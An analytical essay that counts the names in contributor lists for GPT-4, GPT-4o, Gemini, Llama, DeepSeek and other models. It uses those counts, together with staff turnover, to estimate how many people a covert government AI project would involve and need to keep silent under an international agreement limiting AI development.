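# How many people it takes to build a frontier AI model, and how many a secret project would have to keep silent

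## Deciding what to count

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence when its developer finishes it. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as summarising a document, writing computer code or answering exam questions. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of the data, skilled labour and computers for a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

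Developers disclose less about the people. Much of what outsiders know comes from the lists of names at the end of technical reports, which developers compile to give credit rather than to measure labour.

The number of people involved matters outside the industry because some researchers want governments to agree to limit AI development, and a government could sign such an agreement and continue development in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft agreement and lists covert state-backed efforts inside member countries among the threats to it. A hidden project is an AI development effort that its backers conceal from other governments. Anyone who works on a hidden project, or only knows about it, might reveal it.

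Hardware could also expose a hidden project, though perhaps less often than one would expect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. He cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips supply. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Training a full-sized model, however, takes thousands of chips.

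That leaves people as a large part of the trace. Scher's list of ways to find a covert project, ordered by priority, starts with whistleblowers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* likewise treats the people inside a secret facility as the weakest point in its security. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post on whether an AI company could keep very rapid progress to itself, states that the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know. That is plausible, but only evidence about real secret-keepers can show how fast the risk rises.

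Headcounts are also useful to inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking whether the number of employees an organisation claims for a role is about standard, which requires knowing the usual number. The pool of recruits is also limited. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates hundreds to thousands, even including chip designers and chip makers. A hidden team of 300 would be 3 per cent of a pool of 10,000 and 30 per cent of a pool of 1,000.

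### The stages of building a model

Bengio and colleagues divide the work into six stages, from gathering data to monitoring the finished product. The stages overlap, and different organisations sometimes handle different ones.

Building a model starts with data. Engineers collect text, code and images from across the internet and write filters to remove duplicates, private information and harmful material. Some data are licensed, including part of GPT-4's according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and someone has to negotiate the licences. Data workers sort and label examples by hand, though synthetic data, which is written by machines, now replaces part of this labour. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, reports using about 10 trillion synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words) in pre-training.

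Pre-training is the long, costly first stage of training, in which a model learns from this large body of data. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. The cycle repeats for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This work requires researchers to design the model, programmers to split the calculation among the chips, and engineers to find faulty hardware. Somebody must also watch the run, a job that OpenAI listed under its own heading, "training run babysitting", in the GPT-4 credits.

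Post-training is the later stages of development, which turn a pre-trained model into a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for outputs that human raters prefer, or that a program can check, such as working code. Bengio and colleagues say post-training needs only a moderate amount of computing power but a lot of labour. It takes raters, subject experts and people to manage them; OpenAI credited two product managers and an operations manager for "human data" alone. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, so a contributor list from 2023 may understate the share of staff who work on it today, although the use of synthetic data tends to lower that share.

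The boundaries between stages are partly convention. *K2-Horizon*'s developers introduced agentic data, meaning material on multi-step tasks, well before post-training, though they could have waited until then. "Pre-training teams" at two companies may do different jobs.

Evaluation, or testing the model, runs alongside all the other work. For *K2-Horizon*, it helped track progress and catch regressions, which are abilities that a newer version has lost, and the findings shaped later training. The staff include engineers who build tests, researchers who check whether test questions appear in the training data, and red teamers, who attack a model to find how it can do harm. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in outside experts for some of the red teaming and listed them separately from its own contributors.

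Releasing a model to the public adds another set of workers. Product engineers connect the model to a chat window, web search and safety filters, and others keep the service running and watch for abuse. The GPT-4 credits also include lawyers, press staff and people who worked on pricing. A secret project has no public launch and could do without most of these people, though it would still need engineers to run the model for its users.

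The people who look after the computers may work for another company. OpenAI thanked Microsoft for designing and managing infrastructure for GPT-4's training. Analysts measure this computing power in H100-equivalents, one of which equals one Nvidia H100 chip, but the exact definition varies, so the same chip can be rated differently. Scher and colleagues set the unit at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* compares chips on 8-bit operations where the chips support them. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

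Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues give roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about 47 days for that at the 16-bit speed above, and longer in practice, because real clusters fall short of their rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

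It is uncertain how much computing power a hidden project could obtain. In the discussion under its post *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret Chinese effort, before allowing for detection. The group's scenario is set some years ahead, and its range for such an effort is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power at that time, which implies a world stock of more than 100 million H100-equivalents. A secret project with chips in such numbers would need technicians, electricians and guards, whom contributor lists tend to leave out.

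### Four quantities

"Two hundred people built this model" could refer to any of four things.

The count could cover the people the developer credits in its contributor list. Such lists name some people more than once. In the GPT-4 credits, one engineer is listed as throughput lead for pre-training, as execution lead for the work on images, and under several other headings, so there are more entries than people. Each developer also decides whom to leave out. OpenAI named some finance and legal staff, then thanked everyone else in the company, from recruiters to executive assistants, without naming them.

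The number of people it takes to build a frontier model could mean everyone on the developer's payroll. That count includes staff who spend their time on other products, and it leaves out contractors, outside testers and the cloud supplier's engineers.

Or the speaker may mean the amount of work, measured in person-years. A person-year is one person's full-time work for one year. Person-years are the only one of the four measures that an analyst can apply to a project with a different schedule. A job of 100 person-years takes 50 full-time people two years or, if the work divides neatly, 100 people one year.

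The last possibility is to count the people who know the secret. Witting staff are people who know both that the hidden project exists and what it is for. Its managers would try to limit their number through compartmentation, which means telling each person only what the job requires. An unwitting worker can still reveal a clue, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a whistleblower needs enough information to report a violation. This count also includes people who don't build anything, such as the officials who approve the budget. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers. That figure includes construction workers and administrators, so it is a poor guide to how many people knew the project's purpose.

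An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a government agency spends two years on a small secret project and keeps an internal list of contributors like the published ones.

| Group | Credited | Employed by the agency | Person-years | Witting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 researchers and engineers, full time for two years | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 20 engineers from the agency's other teams, three months each | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
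| 12 outside testers, one month each | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 technicians and office staff, half time for two years | 0 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| 8 senior officials elsewhere in government, a few hours a year each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 62 | 90 | 106 | 45 |

All four totals are correct. Using the 62 credited people as the number who had to keep silent would include 27 who never learned what the project was for and leave out ten who did. These errors partly cancel here, but there is no reason to expect that in general. Reading the 106 person-years as 106 people would more than double the number of secret-keepers.

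Staff turnover increases the number of people who know the secret, even if the project stays the same size. If six of the 30 researchers leave after a year and six newcomers replace them, the project still takes 106 person-years and has 90 people on the payroll at any one time. But the number who know rises from 45 to 51, because the six who left still know.

### Two cases and the order of the estimate

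The number of people a project needs depends heavily on how much others have already found out. At one end of the range, a repeat project reproduces a capability that others have reached, mostly with published or copied methods. At the other end, a leading project tries to match or pass the best models of its day.

A repeat project starts out knowing that its goal is possible and roughly which methods work. It may also be able to use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A leading project has to discover what works, and Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas succeed in small experiments but do poorly at larger scale. A leading project therefore needs big experiments, and presumably more people with the rare skills to design and run them. AI agents, which carry out multi-step work such as coding with little human help, could shrink both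 kinds of team. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement enters into force.

A government that secretly repeated a known training run could breach an agreement limiting AI training without advancing the field. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and their figure for DeepSeek-R1 is about four times that. A project could also begin by repeating known results and then try to go past them, in which case its staff would probably grow.

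The estimate for either case takes seven steps. Each uses the result of the one before, so an early mistake carries through to the end. It is therefore better to pass a range to the next step than a single figure.

1. Count the people whom contributor lists credit for known models, each person once.
2. Look at developers that report unusually small teams, to see how low the number can go.
3. Add the people whom the lists leave out, such as contractors, data-centre staff and suppliers' engineers.
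4. Express the total in person-years, and adjust it for the work that known methods and AI agents would save a repeat project or a leading one.
5. Work out how many people would be witting, which means removing those whom compartmentation would keep in the dark and adding officials, security officers and people who have left.
6. Combine that number with the project's length and a leak rate, the chance that one person who knows a secret reveals it in one year, to obtain the chance of exposure.
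7. Compare the answer with past secret programmes whose size and fate historians know.

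## Counting the names in the GPT-4, Gemini and Llama reports

OpenAI sorted its GPT-4 credits by task into seven sections, from pre-training to a final one for legal, press and finance work. Each section lists names under headings such as "hardware correctness" or "refusals". Many people appear under several headings, so counting them takes four steps.

1. Copy every name into a list, along with its section and heading. The GPT-4 credits yield 816 entries.
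2. Sort the entries by name and merge those that belong to the same person.
3. Count the different people within each section.
4. Go through the sections in order and, in each, count only the people who have not appeared in an earlier one. These smaller figures add up to the total.

The GPT-4 Technical Report lists 279 people, who appear about three times each on average. Joost Huizinga appears ten times, for work ranging from early fine-tuning experiments to the blog post.

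Merging duplicate entries takes some judgement. One system administrator appears as both Mario Saltarelli and Mario Salterelli, Dan Mossing is also listed as Daniel Mossing, and one internal tester appears under his first name only. A program that matched exact spellings would count about six people too many. Two testers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Shyamal Anadkat, each appear twice under a single heading, presumably by mistake. Wrongly merging two people who share a name is harder to spot, so the total could be off by one or two.

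| Section of the GPT-4 credits | Entries | Different people | People not in an earlier section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 125 | 68 | 68 |
| Long context (handling long texts) | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Vision (handling images) | 67 | 38 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | 180 | 71 | 50 |
| Evaluation and analysis | 257 | 128 | 68 |
| Deployment | 89 | 68 | 40 |
| Additional contributions | 86 | 84 | 34 |
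| Whole list | 816 | 279 | 279 |

Adding up the people in each section gives 465, which is 186 too many because OpenAI's staff moved between stages. Seven of the eight people who worked on long context also worked on pre-training.

The GPT-4 report lists pre-training contributors under seven headings: core contributors (18 names), compute cluster scaling (10), data (36), distributed training infrastructure (14), hardware correctness (8), optimisation and architecture (15) and training run babysitting (24). All but one of the 24 people who watched over the training run also appear under at least one of the other six headings. Most of the people who kept the system running had also helped build it, so an estimate that assigned a separate team to each job would be too high.

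Even the 68 are not all engineers. Che Chang and Sheila Dunning are listed under both pre-training data and legal, perhaps because they handled data licences.

The first four sections of the GPT-4 report's contributor list cover training, and 137 people appear in at least one of them. The other 142 appear only under evaluation, deployment or additional contributions. For estimating how many people trained GPT-4, 137 is therefore a better starting point than the full 279. A secret project would still need a few of the other 142, such as the evaluators.

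OpenAI also identified core contributors in six of the seven sections. They number 85 when each person is counted once, or 30 per cent of everyone on the list.

### OpenAI's later lists

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, takes in text, sound, images and video and can reply in text, sound or images. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) ends with a longer list, and the same procedure finds 412 people in it. The total counts Steve Lee once, although the name appears twice in a row and could belong to two people.

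The "Language" part of the list has 222 people. The leads and core contributors for sound, images and computing systems add 51, and those for safety add 35, which makes 308. The remaining 104 people appear only under headings such as leadership, legal, marketing, security, pricing and the writing of the system card.

Some of these headings add fewer people to the count than they list. OpenAI credits 77 people with writing the blog post that announced GPT-4o, but 63 of them already appear further up the list for other work or in a leadership role, so the heading adds 14. The legal heading lists seven people and adds six.

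OpenAI used the label "core contributor" differently for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For GPT-4, it printed a short job description beside each core contributor's name, such as "throughput lead" or "reward model lead". For GPT-4o, it listed the leads separately and applied the label to 280 people, 68 per cent of the list. Comparing only the core contributors would suggest that the central team more than tripled in 17 months. The 72 people OpenAI lists as leads on GPT-4o's language, multimodal, systems and safety work are a closer match for GPT-4's 85 core contributors.

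OpenAI also stopped giving enough detail to count the pre-training staff. It names three pre-training leads, along with leads for data, architecture and optimisation, but lists everyone else who worked on language in one alphabetical group.

About 140 of the 279 people credited for GPT-4 appear again for GPT-4o, which gives a rough idea of how quickly the staff changed. The share was higher in pre-training, where 46 of the 68 reappear, including 14 of the 18 core contributors. People missing from the GPT-4o list had not necessarily left OpenAI, which was working on other models at the same time. Together the two lists name about 550 people.

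OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and has a shorter list of 124 people in alphabetical order without roles. Of these, 43 also appear in the earlier GPT-4o credits, which list Hannah Wong under communications and Ashley Pantuliano under legal, so the 124 are not all technical staff either.

The two gpt-oss models are the closest thing in OpenAI's published lists to a repeat project. When OpenAI tested how often its models could reproduce code changes made by its own employees, the gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini, which it had released a few months earlier. They were therefore close to an existing model, at least on that test, and OpenAI credited less than a third as many people for them as for GPT-4o.

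A newcomer would probably need more than 124 people. The gpt-oss team could presumably use training software, data and computers that hundreds of colleagues had built for other models, while a government starting from published methods would have to build or copy all of that.

### Google's lists

Google's lists are much longer. The first Gemini report, *Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud et al., 2023), credits about 1,340 people: 78 leads, some 710 core contributors, some 545 contributors and 11 people with overall responsibility for the programme or its technical direction. Of the 78 leads, 44 worked on the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, and 34 on the model itself. This list comes from a revised edition of the December 2023 report, since the chatbot was called Bard until February 2024.

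Unlike OpenAI, Google defines its categories:

- A lead was responsible for a sub-team throughout the project.
- A core contributor had a significant impact throughout the project.
- A contributor was only partially involved.
- A programme lead handled the organisational side.
- An overall lead set the technical direction, either of post-training or of the whole effort.

Within each category the order of names is random, and Google describes the contributions as equal.

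These definitions help, but they don't show how much time each person spent on the model. Google's core contributors, whom it credits with "significant impact throughout", include both its co-founder Sergey Brin and engineers who may have worked on nothing else for a year. Readers also can't separate pre-training staff from the rest, because Google gives job titles only for the leads.

The same note calls Gemini "a cross-Google effort" and lists seven participating parts of the company, including Google DeepMind, Google Research, the Bard and Assistant teams, and Cloud. OpenAI in early 2023 was a much smaller company with few other products. A large company can borrow specialists in compilers, networks or speech for a few weeks each, and under Google's rules each of them can be listed as a contributor. So part of the gap between 279 and 1,340 comes from how the two companies organise their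 work.

Repeated names make a list this long hard to count exactly. Fan Yang appears three times, once as a core contributor and twice as a contributor. These could be three people at Google, or one person listed more than once. Cosmo Du and Abe Ittycheriah each appear as both a lead and a contributor, and those are probably duplicate entries. Such errors could change the total by perhaps ten or twenty, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

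Two years later, *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) has a still longer list, with well over 2,000 names. They all appear under the single heading "Contributors", with no leads or core group. Some people appear twice, including Raia Hadsell and, almost certainly, Anastasios Kementsietsidis, who is also listed as Tasos Kementsietsidis.

The initials of the first 43 people listed spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash", so a place near the top of the list is not evidence that someone contributed most.

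It is hard to say how much of the growth between the two Google lists reflects extra labour, because Gemini had spread into more products by 2025. *Gemini 2.5* cites Google's announcements of AI answers in its search engine, spoken summaries in its NotebookLM research tool and image editing in the Gemini app. Each product has engineers who might reasonably claim some credit.

Google also seems to have broadened its definition of a contributor. In the first report, it thanked Alexandra Belias, Ana Ramalho and Anand Rao for discussion and feedback on the text, but did not include them in the list of contributors. All three are listed as contributors to Gemini 2.5. They may have taken on other work in the meantime, but their inclusion would also be consistent with a looser standard. With only a single category of contributor, the lighter contributions can't be removed to make the counts comparable.

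*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits close to 90 people with an embedding model, which turns text, images and other material into lists of numbers that software can compare. The model does a much narrower job than a general-purpose one and builds on Gemini, so the long list of names suggests that crediting many people is partly a habit at Google.

### Meta's lists

Meta started with the shortest author lists of the three companies. Its first Llama paper, in February 2023, had 14 authors. The Llama 2 paper, five months later, had 68, six of whom were also on the first. *Gemini* lists all 68 in its references.

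Being listed as an author on a research paper normally requires a larger contribution than being named on a credits page. The Llama 2 paper lists 68 authors, who are unlikely to be everyone who helped, since the project produced a family of models with up to 70 billion weights and a chat version that needed fine-tuning and safety work. The figure is better treated as the size of the research team.

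Meta changed its approach with *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which credits more than 500 people. Its crediting rule is the most useful the three companies have published because it is based on time worked. Core contributors worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project, and contributors for at least one-fifth.

Those thresholds give a range of labour for any count of names. If 100 core contributors and 100 other contributors each worked full time while on the project, the core contributors would supply the equivalent of 67 to 100 full-time people for the whole project and the others 20 to 67, for a total of 87 to 167. If some of them split their time between Llama and other work, the true figure could be below 87.

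Under Meta's rule, an engineer who spent six weeks of an 18-month project fixing a serious fault in the training run would fall short of one-fifth and get no credit. Under Google's rules, the same engineer would probably count as a contributor. The rise from 68 names to more than 500 in a year therefore reflects both real growth in the team and a change in how Meta decided whom to name.

Meta released the next version, Llama 4, in April 2025 with an announcement and a model card, and without a comparable research paper.

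### The lists side by side

The table gives the number of different people for each model. "Core" follows each developer's own definition, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Model | Date of list | All names | Core names | Pre-training names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 279 | 85 | 68 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 68 | – | – |
| Gemini | December 2023, later revised | about 1,340 | about 710, plus 89 leads | – |
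| Llama 3 | July 2024 | more than 500 | a separate group, defined by time | – |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 412 | 280, plus 28 leads outside the core group | leads only |
| Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | well over 2,000 | – | – |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 124 | – | – |

The totals run from 68 to more than 2,000, a factor of about thirty, but this does not show that one of these models took thirty times as much work as another. The pre-training column has only one complete figure, from 2023. This is a serious gap because pre-training is the part of the work that a secret project could least easily skip.

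### What makes a list longer

Companies credit some people out of courtesy. The GPT-4 credits include 62 employees who tried to make the model misbehave before its release, and 12 of them have no other credit. Some may have spent weeks on this testing and others an afternoon. OpenAI also credits its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other senior managers, who had the rest of the company to run.

Developers also credit earlier work. One heading in the GPT-4 list covers "foundational" research on training models from human feedback, including InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. The 14 people under that heading include Katarina Slama, who appears nowhere else in the list. A repeat project that could read the published research would not need to employ the original researchers.

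Part-time work also lengthens a list, because someone who spent two weeks on the model gets the same line as someone who spent two years. The first Gemini list names 545 people as "contributors", about 40 per cent of the total, and Google describes them as partially involved. Google doesn't say how much time they spent, but if each spent, for example, a fifth of their time on the project, they would amount to 109 full-time people.

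The last large group is product staff, who build or sell what the public uses. The 44 leads for the Gemini app belong here, as do OpenAI's front-end and pricing staff. This group is the easiest to remove when the developer has labelled it, as OpenAI did in 2023 and 2024, but impossible to remove from an unlabelled list such as the one for Gemini 2.5.

All of this raises the count, but even a long list can understate the number of people involved because it leaves out contractors and data-centre staff.

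### How the rules for credit affect comparisons

Comparing two lists of names is less reliable when they follow different rules for whom to include, and these rules differ even within one company. The safest approach is to compare the narrowest group that both developers define similarly.

People with a named responsibility are the best candidates. OpenAI listed 85 of them among 279 names for GPT-4, and 72 leads among 412 names for GPT-4o. Google listed 89 among about 1,340 names for Gemini, counting 78 leads and 11 people with overall roles. The number of people in charge of something therefore stayed between 70 and 90, while the total number of names varied almost fivefold.

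One explanation is that building a frontier model involves several dozen distinct jobs, each needing an owner, whatever the company's size. Another is that companies avoid handing out too many titles. Three lists from two companies are not enough to tell which is right. If the first explanation is right, a secret project on the scale of GPT-4 would struggle with only 20 or 30 experienced people, unless each of them did several of the jobs or known methods made some of the jobs unnecessary.

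Another difficulty is that people change employers, so pooling several companies' lists to measure the total number of experts would count some people twice. Jiahui Yu co-led image understanding on Gemini and appears in the GPT-4o credits as a lead for visual perception. Amelia Glaese, who led the human data work on Gemini, is almost certainly the Mia Glaese listed as one of the human data leads on GPT-4o. Comparing spellings alone would not reveal the second duplicate.

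### Who still publishes a list

The long lists from 2023 to 2025 show how many people three American companies credited when AI agents did much less of the coding than they do now. They provide little evidence about the staff behind the strongest models of 2026. Newer lists tend to cover smaller or more specialised models, or to come from Chinese developers.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and xAI, which makes Grok, have generally published documentation for their models without naming the people who built them. Outside analysts have to rely on evidence such as total headcount or professional networking sites, neither of which shows who worked on which model.

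Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still name their staff. *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 core contributors to a model from the company Zhipu, followed by a longer group of other contributors. The core group is of the same order of magnitude as the lead groups at OpenAI and Google, though Zhipu does not explain what "core" means.

Chinese names in Latin letters are harder to count because many different names look identical without the characters. Zhipu prints the characters beside one name, Shuang Li, presumably to distinguish that person from a colleague. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), for a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, lists names alphabetically, and Aoxue Zhang and Di Wu each appear twice in a row. The list gives no roles, so readers cannot tell whether these are four people or two. ByteDance also says that some of the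 names are aliases that staff use inside the company. An outsider can still count the entries, but cannot reliably match them with earlier lists or with the names on published research.

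## Counting DeepSeek's staff and other small teams

The best evidence on how small a capable team can be comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023. Each of its major reports credits staff by name, under much the same headings, and marks anyone who has since left with an asterisk. Outsiders can therefore count the team and track how it changes.

### DeepSeek's three lists

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a general-purpose model that the company released in December 2024. It groups its credits under research and engineering, data annotation (labelling and writing training examples by hand), and business and compliance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses the same headings, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which followed in June 2026, drops data annotation.

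| Heading | V3 | V3.2 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | 150 | 211 | 270 |
| – of whom marked as having left | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Data annotation | 31 | 27 | no heading |
| Business and compliance | 18 | 24 | 48 |
| All entries | 199 | 262 | 318 |

Two names on the V3 list appear under two headings, so its 199 entries probably represent 197 people. The V4 list includes the name Yao Li twice in a row, which could mean two people or a mistake.

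The research and engineering staff grew by 80 per cent in 18 months. Excluding people who had left, the figures are 140, 203 and 260. The business staff doubled in the last six months of that period, perhaps because the company had more customers and regulators to deal with.

All 27 annotators on the V3.2 list had also been on V3's, and the other four from V3 had moved to the business heading or stayed on as engineers. V4 credits none of them, except possibly one person in the business section whose name might be a fuller spelling of an annotator's. DeepSeek may have handed the work to contractors, replaced it with synthetic data or stopped crediting it. If the 27 were still at work, counting them would bring the V4 total to about 345, so the growth from 262 to 318 probably understates the real increase.

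DeepSeek's V3 list has 150 researchers and engineers. That is far fewer than the 1,340 people Google credited for the first Gemini, but slightly more than the 137 OpenAI credited in 2023 with training GPT-4.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's strongest claims for V3 came from comparisons with models that answer without first reasoning at length, though OpenAI had already released a reasoning model, o1-preview, that autumn. V3.2 matched GPT-5, then four months old, on several reasoning tests. DeepSeek conceded that V3.2 had narrower knowledge than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, needed more text to reach an answer, and did worse on complex tasks.

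DeepSeek estimated from reasoning tests that V4 was three to six months behind the best models. On the company's internal test of coding agents, V4 only came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025, so the gap in that kind of work was about six months or more. Developers choose which tests to publish, so these figures are probably somewhat flattering. Even so, DeepSeek, with 200 to 300 credited staff, stayed within about a year of the leaders for 18 months.

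### How many people leave each year

Counting the asterisks on one list doesn't give a yearly rate of departure, because DeepSeek doesn't say when each person left. Three of the ten people marked on the V4 list already had an asterisk on V3.2's, and another five marked on V3.2's list are missing from V4's altogether. Comparing names across two lists works better:

1. Take the researchers and engineers on the earlier list who have no asterisk. They were still on the team when DeepSeek compiled it.
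2. Look up each name on the later list and note whether it is unmarked, marked, under another heading or missing.
3. Check the missing names for changes of spelling. Y.K. Li on the V3 list, for example, is almost certainly the Yukun Li on V3.2's.
4. Count as departures the people who are marked and those who are still missing.
5. Convert the result to a yearly rate. If *d* people out of *n* leave in *m* months, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − *d*/*n*)^(12/*m*).

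| | V3 to V3.2 | V3.2 to V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked engineers on the earlier list | 140 | 203 |
| Marked on the later list | 5 | 7 |
| Missing from the later list | 3 | 2 |
| Moved to business and compliance | 2 | 0 |
| Still listed as engineers, unmarked | 130 | 194 |
| Months between the lists | 12 | 6 |
| Yearly rate of departure | 6% | 9% |

Pooling the two periods gives 17 departures in about 240 person-years, or 7 per cent a year. A team of 200 would lose about 14 people a year at that rate, and in a secret project each of them would leave knowing the secret.

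Both rates are uncertain. The count of 194 includes three people whose names seem to have changed spelling between V3.2 and V4. Two of these matches are fairly safe (one is H. Zhang becoming Han Zhang), but the third rests on little more than a shared surname. If all three people had left, the second rate would be 11 per cent. The V3 list comes from a February 2025 edition, so its asterisks may be two months newer than the model, which would raise the first rate to 7 per cent.

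Someone missing from a list hasn't always left the company, and someone marked with an asterisk as having left may return. Yuting Yan appears under business on the V3 list, is absent from V3.2's and is back on V4's. Yiyang Ma has an asterisk on the V3 list but not on the later two, presumably after rejoining.

The method also misses people who join and leave between two lists. The V3.2 list includes three people with asterisks who were not on V3's, and counting them would raise the pooled rate to about 8 per cent. Others may have joined and left without being credited.

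Finally, eight departures out of 140 is a small sample, and the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 per cent. The apparent rise from 6 to 9 per cent is therefore weak evidence that people had begun to leave faster. A range of 5 to 12 per cent a year seems reasonable for DeepSeek, but it might not hold for other companies, and it is even less likely to hold for a government laboratory whose staff may not be free to resign.

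Of the 140 engineers listed without an asterisk for V3, 125, or 89 per cent, were still listed without one at the end of the 18 months. Only about half stayed on between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o lists. The difference probably reflects rules for credit more than resignations. DeepSeek seems to credit nearly all its research staff for each major model, whatever they worked on, while OpenAI credited those who had worked on that model.

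DeepSeek's lists therefore give a good idea of how many researchers the company employed, but they overstate the labour that went into any one model. The engineers credited for V3.2 also produced other work in the same year, including a model for mathematical proofs.

### The Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek's authors

A staff list shows how many people a developer has, but not how experienced they are. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, traces where each researcher named on five DeepSeek papers had studied and worked, and how often other researchers had cited them. DeepSeek published the papers between January 2024 and February 2025.

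Asia Business Daily's *Hoover Institution at Stanford Analyzes 201 Researchers* gives 232 authors for the five papers, while Zegart and Johnston's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* gives 223. The V3 report alone lists 197 names. If it was one of the five, as seems likely, the other four added only 26 to 35 people between them, which fits the idea that DeepSeek credits much the same staff each time.

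The study established the backgrounds of 201 people, about nine-tenths of the authors. People who are hard to trace probably tend to be younger and less published, so the findings may make the team look slightly more experienced than it was.

According to the Hoover Institution, 171 of the 201 were affiliated with a Chinese university or research institution at the time. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had some experience in the United States, and most of them had returned to China. So a government with a strong university system could probably staff a project of this size from its own graduates, without recruiting abroad, which foreigners might notice.

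Zegart and Johnston also single out a "key team" of 31 top contributors, about one in seven of the authors. Zegart and Johnston report that its members averaged more than 1,500 citations and use the figure to reject the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced people.

The key team's median citation count is far below its average because a few very well-known researchers pull the average up. In a later update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, by Johnston and Zegart, gives the team's median as roughly 700 citations before the update and 1,200 after it. Before the update, the median for all the researchers in the study was 249, so the typical member of the key team had nearly three times as many citations as the typical researcher.

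Citations are an imperfect measure of skill. The median citation count for the whole group rose from 249 to 681 between the two versions of the study, and Johnston and Zegart attribute part of the rise to the attention that DeepSeek's 2025 papers received. An engineer who keeps thousands of chips running may have hardly any citations.

The key team of 31 and the 125 engineers who stayed for 18 months are both stable cores in a sense, but only the 31 stand out for their contributions. They would be the harder group for a secret project to replace. A government could match DeepSeek's headcount by hiring 150 average engineers, but they would not be as capable a team.

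### Trinity Large

A much smaller group produced Trinity Large, an open-weight model that the American start-up Arcee AI released in early 2026. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 people on its title page, 16 from Arcee and seven from Prime Intellect, which develops training software and supplies computing power. A third company, DatologyAI, is listed only as a team, so the full number is higher.

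Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek's. Some of its weights form groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model has 400 billion weights but uses only 13 billion for each token, so it is much cheaper to train than its full size suggests.

A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six operations per active weight per token. Trinity Large has 13 billion active weights and was pre-trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

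| Model | People credited | Weights used per token | Tokens in pre-training | Operations (rule of thumb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 197 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large (early 2026) | 23, plus a data team | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (June 2026) | 318 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The rule leaves out post-training and many details of each model's design, but its result for V3 is close to the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

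By this measure, Trinity Large took about 40 per cent of the computing power that DeepSeek used for V3 more than a year before. It was probably well behind the best models when it came out, so it is weak evidence about what a frontier model requires. It matters more for arms control, because a few dozen people carried out a training run slightly above the 10²⁴ operations that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow.

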